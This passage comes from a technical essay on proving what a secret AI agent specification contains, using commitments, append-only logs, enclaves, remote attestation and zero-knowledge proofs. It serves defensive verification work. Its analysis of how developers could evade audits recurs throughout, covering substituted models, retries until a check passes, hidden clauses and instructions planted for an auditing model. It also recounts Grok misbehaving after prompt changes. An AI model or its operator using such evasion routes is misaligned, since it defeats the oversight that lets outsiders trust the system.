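Even so, a seller who has verified that clause 23 is genuine knows very little about the other 63 clauses, and could still be badly wrong about what the agent's instructions require. Clause 58 might allow the agent to share bids with companies that the developer partly owns. Clause 2 might define "seller" so that the promise covers only some of the companies that bid.

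Merkle trees can prove that an exact item, such as a known photograph, is absent, but that proof doesn't rule out variations of the item. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes using them so that companies can prove that a particular item was, or was not, in a model's training data. One construction gives every possible item a fixed place in the tree, computed from the item itself, so an empty place proves absence. A developer could use it to prove that the sentence "Prefer Acme" is missing from its specification, but "Give Acme the benefit of the doubt" would have a different place. Ruling out every clause with that effect still requires a full reading by an assessor or a zero-knowledge proof about the unopened clauses.

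The developer also chooses which clauses to reveal, and will naturally choose attractive ones. nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a draft whose standing is unclear, avoids this by using public random numbers to pick the items after the commitment is made. Random selection doesn't work well for 64 clauses, because if one clause is bad and the draw opens eight, the chance of finding it is 12.5%, and the draw might well expose the price ceiling. It suits large sets of records better. If a developer commits to the transcripts of 10,000 negotiations and 1% of them contain a violation, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

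### Dates the developer can't choose

A commitment proves little about timing if the developer supplies the date. After a complaint, the developer could write a harmless specification, commit to it and backdate the commitment by a year. An independent timestamp prevents this. The developer usually sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs both without seeing the text. The signature shows that the text existed by that date, though the developer may have written it much earlier.

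Sellers also need to know which version applied to their own bid, and separate timestamps don't reveal whether the developer has left a version out. An append-only log, where the operator can add entries but not change or delete them, is more useful. The best-known examples are Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites, and Sigstore, which does the same kind of thing for signed software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes a similar approach to signing AI models, and its researchers have released a library for this.

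Such a log usually keeps its entries in a growing Merkle tree, and its operator signs the root at intervals. Anyone who saved last month's root can ask for a short proof that this month's tree contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator has deleted an entry, it can't produce that proof. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so users have to compare the roots they received or rely on independent witnesses who sign them.

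For the purchasing agent, each log entry would contain a version number, a starting time and a commitment. A seller who sent a bid on 12 May would look up the last entry that took effect before that bid. In a dispute, the developer would have to open only that entry.

At least one company, TheHiveryIQ, is selling such a product, called *Refusal Ledger*. It records each change to an AI system's policy in a Merkle log and uses a separate proof to show that a hidden threshold lies within published bounds. The company reports on its page that tests of the cryptographic core succeeded, and says the product does not judge whether the threshold is sensible.

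### Anthropic's ledger of software vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used commitments for a different kind of secret. It uses its Claude models to find security flaws in widely used software and can't publish the details until the software's maintainers have had time to fix them. On 7 April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) listed 15 SHA-3-224 hashes of vulnerability reports and working exploits. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They pointed out that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

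A commitment is binding only if nobody can find two documents with the same hash, because its author chooses both the text to commit to and any text to substitute later. SHA-3 is believed to meet this condition. Carlini and colleagues say that they rely on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to the document, which is a weaker condition. Preimage resistance also doesn't protect a document that someone can guess.

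Anthropic put a public ledger online in May. On 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), it held 7,349 entries, each a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the details go into a structured text file with its fields in alphabetical order, no spaces between elements and a fixed character encoding. After Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can download its file, hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

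The page's list of fields does not include a random number, but an outsider would struggle to guess a whole entry because it contains an identifier, a creation time, a long description and the hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. This protection depends on the content, and someone who obtained a copy of the report could confirm that it was genuine. A developer that used the same format for short contractual clauses should add a random number to each.

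Anthropic discloses each entry in stages, starting with only the hash and a date. Once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the status, the severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw. A developer could disclose a specification similarly, publishing the version number first, then the attested claims, and the text only after the version is retired.

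Withdrawn entries keep their hash and date and are marked as withdrawn. If an edit changes the details of a finding, Anthropic adds a new entry and withdraws the old one. An entry withdrawn before disclosure shows nothing else, so outsiders can see that something changed but not what. Anthropic sometimes withdraws a report it has already published and takes down the underlying file, and anyone who doesn't already have a copy can then no longer check the hash.

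The dates are the weakest part of the scheme. An earlier note in Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described the hash as "proof of possession", published immediately after an outside security firm had validated the finding. According to the November version, the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider should therefore date an entry from the earliest independent copy of the ledger. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the page's totals on a public mailing list on 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced the page. If Coopersmith had also posted the hashes, the list's archive would have given each one an independent date.

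Opening commitments on time has also been difficult. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten unopened findings that were already past the 90-day window, with 168 more due within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy also allowed a 45-day wait after a fix, 14-day extensions and further exceptions, so the ten were not necessarily breaches. But if the exceptions are that broad, an outsider can't tell when an entry is overdue. Anthropic did keep updating the ledger, and the November page was its fortieth revision.

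The ledger covers software vulnerabilities, not the goals of Claude or any other agent. No developer appears to have published a commitment to an undisclosed specification. A short search of the web and research papers found none, though it did not cover news reports and could have missed one. Computing a hash takes negligible resources, so a more likely explanation is that no customer or regulator has asked for such a commitment.

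### Tang's proposal for identity hashes and escrow

In 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a fuller scheme for AI models. Tang complains that outsiders can't confirm that the model a company tested for safety is the one they are using, or that the published test record is complete. Operating system makers can already identify a release by the hashes of its components, but an AI model may change from one day to the next while keeping the same name.

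Under the proposal, a company would publish an identity hash as part of the name of each model version it deploys. Others should be able to reproduce the model's outputs under deterministic inference, in which the same input always produces the same output. Commercial services don't generally guarantee determinism today. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider similarly begins by publishing a hash of a confidential reference model when it launches a service. The provider then returns a commitment to some of the model's internal results with every answer, so that a user can request an audit later.

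Tang would also have the company run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, which would record the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. This would make it hard to edit an embarrassing answer out of a transcript. But the company could run the tests several times and publish the best run, unless it also had to log the start of every run.

Finally, the company would place an exact copy of the model in escrow with a third party, who would release it under conditions agreed in advance. For example, Tang suggests releasing it once public models have overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. People could then check the old hash and transcripts against the real model. This condition makes sense for safety, but it is easier to dispute than a calendar date because somebody has to decide when it is met. A company that prefers to keep its model secret could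 dispute that decision for years.

The purchasing agent's developer could adapt the scheme with little effort. It would extend the identity hash to cover the model, the prompt and the filter, and include a random number to protect the prompt. It would deposit the opening of each version with an escrow holder, who would release it 12 months after the version went out of use. By then the old price ceiling would probably be of little use to sellers, but the fraud rules might still be in force and need a longer delay. The holder should check on the day of deposit that the opening matches the published commitment. Otherwise, the developer could deposit an empty file and nobody would know until the release.

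### How commitments fail

A developer can commit to many texts and later open the one that suits it. With 1,024 commitments, it could cover every combination of ten yes-or-no rules and answer any complaint about them with a specification that shows no fault. To prevent this, each agent can be limited to one numbered series of commitments and required to quote the current entry in its first message to each seller. This ties each negotiation to a single commitment. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends a similarly strict rule for disputes over who owns an AI model. If several claims pass the technical test, or a valid earlier commitment is missing, the result is inconclusive and nobody is awarded the model. Sellers could likewise agree to accept neither specification if a developer opens two for the same period.

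A developer may also never open the commitment. The mathematics doesn't force it to, and nobody else can distinguish an unopened commitment from 32 random bytes. Escrow with a fixed release date solves most of this problem, as long as the escrow holder is independent. If the text has to stay secret indefinitely, the developer can open the commitment to an assessor, who can quote *c* in a signed statement. Sellers then know that the assessor read the committed text, but have to trust the assessor's account of it.

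If the developer loses the 256-bit random number *r*, it can't open the commitment even if it still has the text. Outsiders can't tell a real loss from a pretended one, so a contract should treat a lost opening as a refusal. To guard against loss, the developer can split *r* into three shares and give them to different people, so that any two shares restore it and one alone reveals nothing. The developer also has to protect *r* from theft, because if a thief publishes it, sellers will again need only 101 guesses.

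A commitment alone cannot fix the remaining failure, in which the agent runs on a different text from the committed one, much as Grok ran on an altered prompt after an unauthorised change. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of 20 August 2025, published after that incident, still described no measures to prevent such changes. A commitment to the approved prompt would have let outsiders prove the discrepancy, but only if they had also obtained the running prompt, which requires evidence from the machine that runs the agent.

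## Using secure hardware to show which specification is running

In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved three times after changes to its instructions that the company described as unauthorised or unexpected. In two of these cases, a new prompt in February made Grok briefly censor certain sources, and another change early on 14 May led it to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" both times, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the May change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub.

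The public prompt files did not help when Grok posted antisemitic comments on X in July. Late on the 7th, an update to other code in the system had brought back deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI quoted one of the sentences it held responsible, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found this sentence nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Chan calls the July change unauthorised, but by xAI's account it was a faulty software update. If xAI's account is right, stricter rules about who may edit the prompt file would not have stopped it, because the old instructions came in through different code.

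In mid-July xAI changed Grok 4's prompt and did post the new wording, as Willison (2025) noted. So the public files were only sometimes current, and an outsider could not tell when.

Even a current file may be incomplete. According to xAI's GitHub page, the prompts are written as Jinja templates, with blanks that a program fills in as it runs. The full prompt exists only once that program has finished. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

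### Guessing the model from its answers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an outsider can tell from a service's answers if it runs the model its provider claims. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays for a large model and the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper one, often a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried six kinds of test.

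| Test | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% correct on quantised copies, the same as guessing | Earlier work reached about 98%, but only between unrelated models |
| Ask the model what it is | It gives its family name and maker at best | One line in the system prompt can give it another name |
| Compare many answers statistically with those of a genuine copy | Detects some quantised versions of larger models | No better than chance if the provider substitutes on one request in five |
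| Run a benchmark | On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy 77.8% | The provider can recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model |
| Switch off random sampling and compare the exact text | Services never matched a local copy in 100 queries | Honest providers fail it too |
| Compare the probabilities the model assigns to each word | The most sensitive of the six | Needs a genuine copy and a provider that discloses the probabilities |

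The models in the study are now old, but most of these weaknesses have little to do with a model's age. A provider that can tell a test from ordinary use can pass the test. Small differences in hardware and software also make genuine copies of a model give different outputs, so a test strict enough to catch careful cheating will also flag honest providers.

Sellers who deal with the purchasing agent are in a weaker position than Cai's customers because they have no copy of the 64 clauses, and so no genuine version to compare answers with. An extra clause that affects one negotiation in a hundred would barely alter the agent's general style. In principle, someone who could see the model's complete word probabilities might notice a hidden system prompt, but Cai and colleagues found no well-known provider that discloses these probabilities.

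They concluded that the most robust answer is a trusted execution environment, and they measured how much it slowed a model running on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. With 64 simultaneous requests, Llama-3-8B produced 943 tokens (word fragments) a second inside the protected environment and 971 outside it, a loss of just under 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A commercial service handles many requests at once, so the smaller loss is more relevant, though the test covered only one small model on one processor.

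### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program the machine's owner cannot read or alter without breaking the hardware. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operating system can read only ciphertext. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data and cryptographic keys. Early versions for larger computers had too little memory for AI models, but newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, and recent Nvidia chips extend the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run language models.

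Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out which program an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the program and its settings to produce a measurement. The measurement has to cover everything that can affect the result. In Cai and colleagues' design, it covers the operating system's kernel, and a small program that starts with the kernel checks the contents of the disk. Without that check, a developer could replace the software on the disk while leaving the kernel unchanged.

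The program then requests a signed report from the hardware and can add a few values of its own. The hardware signs the measurement and these values with a private key that never leaves it. A chain of certificates connects the key to the manufacturer, or to the cloud company if that company designed the enclave.

Finally, the relying party checks the signature and compares the measurement with a value it already knows. If the program's source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compute that value.

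A seller can't compute a measurement that includes the purchasing agent's 64 clauses, because the clauses are secret. Including them would also be unsafe, because the measurement contains no random number to prevent guessing. The developer should therefore load the specification after the program has started. The public program receives the text and its random number, computes the commitment, gives exactly that text to the model, and includes the commitment in the values the hardware signs. Sellers can then confirm that the agent runs on the committed text without seeing any of it.

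For the purchasing agent, a seller would check the manufacturer's signature and then five items:

| Item in the hardware report | What the seller compares it with | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The value computed from the public source code | A different program is running |
| Commitment | The current entry in the developer's log | The agent has another text, or the log is out of date |
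| Hash of the model's weights | The hash in the assessor's statement | The assessor examined another model |
| A random number that the seller chose | The number the seller has just sent | The developer is reusing an old report |
| The enclave's public key | The key that protects the connection | The seller is connected to something else |

With reports like these, outsiders could have noticed Grok's July problem the first time they checked. The code that assembles the prompt would have been part of the measured program, so the faulty update would have changed the measurement.

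AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* points out that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could train the model to do this and keep the plan out of the prompt. That training would change the hash of the weights, but so would any harmless update, and sellers could not tell from the hash which had happened.

### Linking a test result to later answers

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to link a model's test score to the answers it later gives customers. Only hashes become public. The company keeps its model secret, and the auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator, then keeps them secret so that the company can't prepare the model for the questions.

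For the audit, a new enclave creates a key pair and publishes a hardware report that contains the public key. The company and the auditor each check the report, then send the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code and the model from tampering with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall score. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the signed report goes into a public log.

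When a customer later asks the model a question, another enclave fetches that entry and loads the model. The enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the logged one. Otherwise it returns the answer with a report that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the score. A customer who receives a bad answer can show the report to a regulator, and the company can't deny that its model produced it.

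Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype, a heavily quantised Llama-3.1-8B running on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the unquantised model on an ordinary GPU. Its rate of toxic answers was about the same (2.4% against 2.6%). But it was much slower, generating 1.84 tokens a second against 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 against $0.12.

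That makes the enclave version about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, both without an enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase comes from running the language model on an ordinary processor, as this kind of enclave requires. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to bring the total down to about five times, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest it could be much lower. The largest models may still be a problem because they need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted that the protected mode did not work across more than one at the time.

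If the full model is too big for the audit enclave, the design gives the company the option of having an enclave make a quantised copy and sign a report that pairs the hashes of the original and the copy. The auditor tests the copy, and customers use the original. The report proves where the copy came from, but the copy and the original can behave differently, as the gap of 7.5 points on MMLU suggests. For a claim such as "at most two false statements in 1,000 negotiations", a difference of that size could change the result of the audit.

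The purchasing agent would need a hash that covers the prompt and the filter as well as the model. An assessor could then run the 1,000 simulated tenders in an enclave, and each later message to a seller would carry proof that it came from the configuration that passed. The hardware cannot show whether the simulated tenders resemble real ones.

### Putting a public filter around a private agent

Jin and colleagues prove less about the agent and need no audit in advance. Their enclave runs a public wrapper program that contains a filter and handles everything going into or out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts, before the developer loads the private agent, so the measurement reveals nothing about the agent. For each message, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the response.

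They tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The two filters were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which splits an answer into factual claims and checks them by web search. Writing responses and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds.

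The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour (about 19 cents instead of one), mainly because a Nitro Enclave keeps all its software in memory and so needs a larger computer. The difference hardly matters to an agent that places large orders.

To check the implementation, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the tests show that the software works but provide little evidence of how it would fare against a more inventive developer. The filters are a weaker part of the system. Loki wrongly rejected 39% of the true claims in its test set, and a purchasing agent that had that share of its honest statements rejected would be hard to use.

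The developer could also load an agent that runs commands inside the enclave and bypasses the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text from the developer and no executable code. This would suit the purchasing agent, whose private part is mostly its 64 clauses. The price ceiling rule would work well as a public filter, because the program can read the ceiling from the committed text and enforce it without revealing the figure.

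In this experiment, the model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and Llama Guard also ran at an outside service. The public code shows which service the wrapper contacts, and encryption can ensure that it reaches the right one. But neither shows which model answered, so relying parties still face the problem that Cai and colleagues studied. If an agent is built on another company's model, its developer can show which model answered only if that company also offers hardware reports.

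### A program that reads the secret text

The methods described so far can show that the purchasing agent runs on the committed text, but not what the text contains. To check the contents, an assessor could read the text, or a program with public code could read it inside an enclave and release only the result. Nobody appears to have built such a system for an agent's specification.

The closest published design is for evaluating research grant applications. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that a language model in an enclave score applications by a secret rubric. The signed result would link hashes of the application, model, rubric and prompt to the score, so an applicant could confirm, without seeing the rubric, that the agency used the one it declared. The architecture is only a proposal, and the paper reports no measurements.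 For the purchasing agent, the arrangement would be reversed, with public questions applied to a secret document.

For example, a developer may claim that no clause names a seller or relies on a feature that only one known seller has. The developer, or preferably an assessor, publishes the audit program, which consists of its code, an open-weight language model, a list of known sellers and the exact questions. The enclave starts and produces a hardware report. The developer checks this report before anyone else, because a malicious program could leak the text. The developer then encrypts the 64 clauses and the random number and sends them to the enclave.

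The program recomputes the commitment. It searches the text for every name on the list, which needs no AI, and uses the language model to check whether any clause identifies a single seller by description, as a preference for suppliers near a certain town might. The enclave releases only the commitment and a pass or fail result, and the hardware signs both. A seller compares this commitment with the one in the running agent's report. If they match, the agent is running the text that passed.

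The enclave has to output only yes or no, since a written explanation might quote a clause of the specification. It could send the reasons for each answer to the developer alone. The set of questions also needs a limit, because repeated yes-or-no answers about an agent's price ceiling would soon reveal it.

#### When the program is wrong

A hardware report proves which verdict the program gave, but that verdict may be wrong. Suppose the program checks each clause separately and wrongly objects to a harmless one 1% of the time. An honest specification with 64 clauses would then fail about 47% of the time (1 − 0.99^64). The developer needs a way to appeal, most obviously by showing the disputed clause to a human assessor.

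A missed clause is worse, because nobody appeals against a pass. The assessor can estimate how often this happens by planting forbidden clauses in sample specifications and publishing the share that the program finds. Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If the program passes a specification with a forbidden clause 5% of the time, a developer who can submit it twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. The enclave should therefore log the start of every run, and sellers should look at the failures as well as the latest pass.

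#### When the text is meant to mislead

Because the audit program is public, a developer with something to hide can also run it privately on hundreds of wordings of the specification and commit only to one that passes. The assessor could keep some of the questions secret and publish their hash, as in *Attestable Audits*, but sellers would then have to trust the assessor to have asked sensible questions.

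The text could also contain instructions addressed to the program that reads it. Bicakci expects this from grant applicants and proposes a cleaning step that strips out invisible characters, flags sentences that look like commands to the evaluator, and records its findings for auditors. Stripping invisible characters would work equally well for a specification, but flagging commands would not, since a specification consists almost entirely of commands to a language model. "Treat the following supplier as approved" would be suspicious in a grant application but could be an ordinary clause in a specification.

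If the audit program reads the cleaned text but the agent runs on the original, the developer can hide a rule in the difference. Both should use the cleaned text, and the commitment should cover that version. The audit program should also fail any specification that refers to outside material, such as "follow the supplier list provided each morning", because the developer could hide rules there too.

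I would give much more weight to a pass on the name search than to a pass from the language model, because the name search is simple enough for a seller to check by reading the code. A pass from the language model is useful evidence that a developer has not been careless. It is probably weak evidence about a developer who has practised passing the check, until someone has tested the program against people trying to fool it.

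### Commercial services and a pilot

Cloud companies already sell some of the parts. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing runs a language model in an enclave, and a public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt. Customers can check the hardware's report against this list. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference that also aims to keep customers' prompts and the model's outputs private.

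If the purchasing agent's developer maintains the list of approved versions, the developer can add a new prompt at any time and every report will still match the list. Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest for a grant agency and would prefer an independent body to hold the list. The developer's append-only log is a safeguard that is easier to set up, and it at least lets sellers see that a new version appeared and when.

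The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run a pilot of enclave-based evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. As in *Attestable Audits*, the aim is to test a model without the company handing over the model or the evaluator handing over its questions. Schnabl and colleagues mention earlier OpenMined work with enclaves, which they consider less general and harder to reproduce than their own design. For the purchasing agent, the pilot matters mainly as a sign that a government evaluator and a leading AI company are willing to try the arrangement.

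### Messages that bypass the enclave

A hardware report covers only what passes through the enclave. The developer could add a 65th clause to the specification of a second purchasing agent and run it on an ordinary server to deal with sellers who never ask for reports. Sellers can protect themselves by ignoring any message that lacks a valid report, which their software could do automatically.

Leaks are harder to prevent. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read the conversation, because the developer usually relays messages between the user and the agent. An employee of the purchasing agent's developer could then read a bid and phone a rival seller, and every report from the enclave would still be valid. Encrypting bids with a key that exists only inside the enclave would prevent this during the tender. But the buyer eventually has to learn the winning price, and after that,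 confidentiality depends on people not disclosing it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that a trusted computer can show that data came from a particular website, but not that the data is correct. If the agent adds freight costs that it fetches from a table the developer controls, the developer can edit the table to make a favoured seller look cheapest without changing the prompt, the filter or the model. The audit program should therefore treat such tables as part of the specification.

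### Trust in the hardware

Anyone who relies on a hardware report trusts the company whose key authenticates it. In both prototypes, that company is Amazon, which also owns the machines. Jin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the agent's developer already depends on the cloud company and nobody has to trust an additional auditor. A seller does take on a new dependency, but probably a minor one, since Amazon has little to gain from helping a developer cheat on component orders. The arrangement would be a poor one if Amazon owned the purchasing agent.

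Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a manufacturer, but they take much more computation.

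Physical access is a bigger concern here than when companies use enclaves to protect their data from a cloud operator, which is the most common use. A cloud operator would lose customers if caught prying, but a developer that runs the purchasing agent on its own premises controls the machine and has a motive to tamper with it. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves from the major manufacturers. Some let an observer infer secrets from patterns in memory or timing, and others let the machine's owner interfere with what the enclave reads. Manufacturers issue fixes, and the measurement covers the firmware, so a seller can reject reports from versions with known flaws. Sellers should also ask that the agent run on an independent cloud company's hardware, which the developer's staff cannot physically access.

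Governments that want to check each other's AI development face a harder version of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes security features on AI chips as one of six possible layers of verification. Baker and colleagues expect these features to remain vulnerable to circumvention until much more research is done, partly because states may not trust each other's chip suppliers. They would therefore combine them with other layers, such as whistleblower programmes. A company that wants to favour one supplier of components has far less money to spend on breaking a chip than a state does. But a whistleblower programme would still be useful in the company's case, since an employee may know about the second agent or the telephone call, which a hardware report would not reveal.

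## Proving statements about a secret specification with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Because the evidence is mathematical, a seller doesn't have to trust the company that made a chip, as they would with a hardware report.

The purchasing agent's developer is the prover and holds the 64 clauses and the random numbers used to make the commitment. The verifier, who might be a seller, a bank or an assessor, has only the published commitment, the exact statement and the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement for AI services, in which the provider sends a proof with each answer and the user checks it against a public commitment to the model.

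A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier of a false one. A typical target is at most one success in 2^40 (about a trillion) attempts. Zero knowledge means that the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true, could have produced something indistinguishable from the proof without help, so the verifier learns nothing else from it.

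A proof about a hidden text needs a stronger kind of soundness, which guarantees that the developer knows a matching text and not only that one exists. A hash has only 2^256 possible values and there are far more possible texts, so some text with a low spending limit almost certainly matches any given commitment, even if the developer's own text has a high limit. Because the commitment is binding, the developer can't know two matching texts, so the text in the proof must be the one it committed to.

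To build a proof, software translates the check into equations between whole numbers, called constraints, and the prover commits to a value for every step of the calculation. The software then combines the constraints into a polynomial equation that holds at every point only if all the constraints hold. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points. If the degree is a million and the verifier tests a random point among 2^64, false values pass with a probability of about 2^-44, or one in 18 trillion.

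In most current systems, the prover derives the random point from a hash of its own messages. This turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later, but it also lets a dishonest prover retry in private until it gets a favourable point. The chance of cheating successfully on each attempt must therefore be much smaller than the acceptable chance overall.

Buyers should also check that a product sold as "ZK" hides the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the cryptocurrency industry often uses the term for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving a language model's answers, leaves zero knowledge to future work.

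A developer could prove something about the text of its specification today with little computation. Proving something about how the agent produced a particular answer takes a lot of computation, and proving something about how another company trained the model is still mostly a plan.

### A spending limit below a public cap

Suppose that clause 12 limits what the agent may spend on one order, and that the limit, $38,500, is secret. The manufacturer's bank wants to know that no order can exceed $50,000. The developer has committed to its clauses in a Merkle tree, so it can prove a statement about clause 12 alone. If *L* is the secret limit, the proof has to establish that:

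1. the hash of clause 12 and its random number, combined with six other hashes, gives the published root;
2. the figure in clause 12 is *L*;
3. *L* and 50,000 − *L* each fit in 16 binary digits.

The third line expresses *L* ≤ 50,000. Proof systems calculate modulo a large prime *p*, where there are no negative numbers. If *L* were 60,000, 50,000 − *L* would wrap round to *p* − 10,000, which is far too large for 16 binary digits. The prover supplies the digits, and the equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces each digit *b* to be 0 or 1. *L* needs the same check because a value just below *p* would otherwise pass as a small negative limit.

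The second line works only if the clause has a fixed form, such as a label followed by a number. No short program could reliably find the limit in "about forty thousand, or a bit more for urgent parts".

This proof should take well under a second. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), estimate that one step of SHA-256 requires about 7,500 constraints and assume that a graphics processor can prove a million constraints a second. Hashing clause 12 and its path to the root takes roughly 16 such steps, or 120,000 constraints. Hash functions designed for these proofs need about a hundredth as many constraints.

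The bank also wants to know that payments obey the same limit, so the developer's payment program sends a proof with each order that the total is no higher than the figure in clause 12 under the same root. The bank pays only if the proof is valid. The developer can't prove one limit and apply another, as long as the bank checks that the root is the current entry in the developer's log.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide what the proven statements imply. Once the bank has paid an order of $38,200, it knows that the limit is between $38,200 and $50,000. The bank can do little with that information, but the developer shouldn't send these proofs to sellers.

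### A valid proof of the wrong rule

The agent could still spend $60,000 on one purchase by splitting it into two orders of $30,000. Both payments would carry valid proofs, because clause 12 limits each order but not the total. The payment program could also misapply the clause, for example by comparing the limit with the price before freight, and the proofs would still be valid.

*ERC-8354*, a draft standard for agents that act through the Ethereum blockchain, has the same problem. Its proofs show that a particular program evaluated an action against a hidden policy and returned "ALLOW". Each proof applies to one agent, policy, action and executor, and includes a single-use value that prevents reuse.

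In a forum post, one of the drafters explained a warning added to the text. The proof shows that the named program approved the action, not that the program implements the policy its owners intended. A faulty program applies its wrong rule consistently, so all its proofs verify, and someone who sees only the proofs cannot tell it from a correct program.

The draft recommends a public, append-only record of the program's origins, including the versions of its specification and code and how it was reviewed. The drafter concedes that the record can't guarantee a true history, though it would allow a false one to be traced to a name. For the payment program, the bank has a simpler remedy. The code is short and need not be secret, so someone at the bank can read it and ask why it leaves out freight.

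### Why "favours no seller" is harder

Everyone agrees on what it means for one number to be smaller than another. There is no such agreement about favouring a seller, and each obvious definition leaves something out:

- No clause contains a seller's name. A program can check this, but the preference for suppliers near a certain town would pass.
- Swapping the names on identical bids never changes the choice. The same preference would pass again, and a proof of one run of a language model covers only that pair of bids.
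- Every seller wins equally often. This would penalise a seller for being cheaper.

A developer that gets to choose the definition can choose one that its agent satisfies.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* divides automated decisions into a person's intention, a program meant to carry it out, the program's input and its output. A proof can establish that the output came from running the program on the input, but the program may still fail to reflect the intention. In the survey's example, a driver wants a car to stop at stop signs, but the program might miss a sign half covered in snow. The gap between intention and program is wider with words such as "fair" or "honest", because people keep meeting cases that no list of rules anticipated.

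A seller may not need proof of the whole property. For each tender, the developer could commit to every bid and prove that the winner had the lowest total cost, without revealing the losing bids. Each seller could check that its own bid was included. The proof would also have to apply the fraud rules, since the agent may have a good reason to reject a cheap bid. Such a proof would be stronger evidence about the final choice than a promise of impartiality, but it would not show whom the agent invited to bid or which sellers it encouraged to improve their offers.

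### Proving which model produced an answer

A proof about a model's answer has to cover billions of multiplications, and early systems were slow. In 2024, zkLLM took about 13 minutes (803 seconds) to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). ZKML, another system from that year, needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters.

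Later designs spread the work over many processors. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the layers with a chain of hashes, so different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

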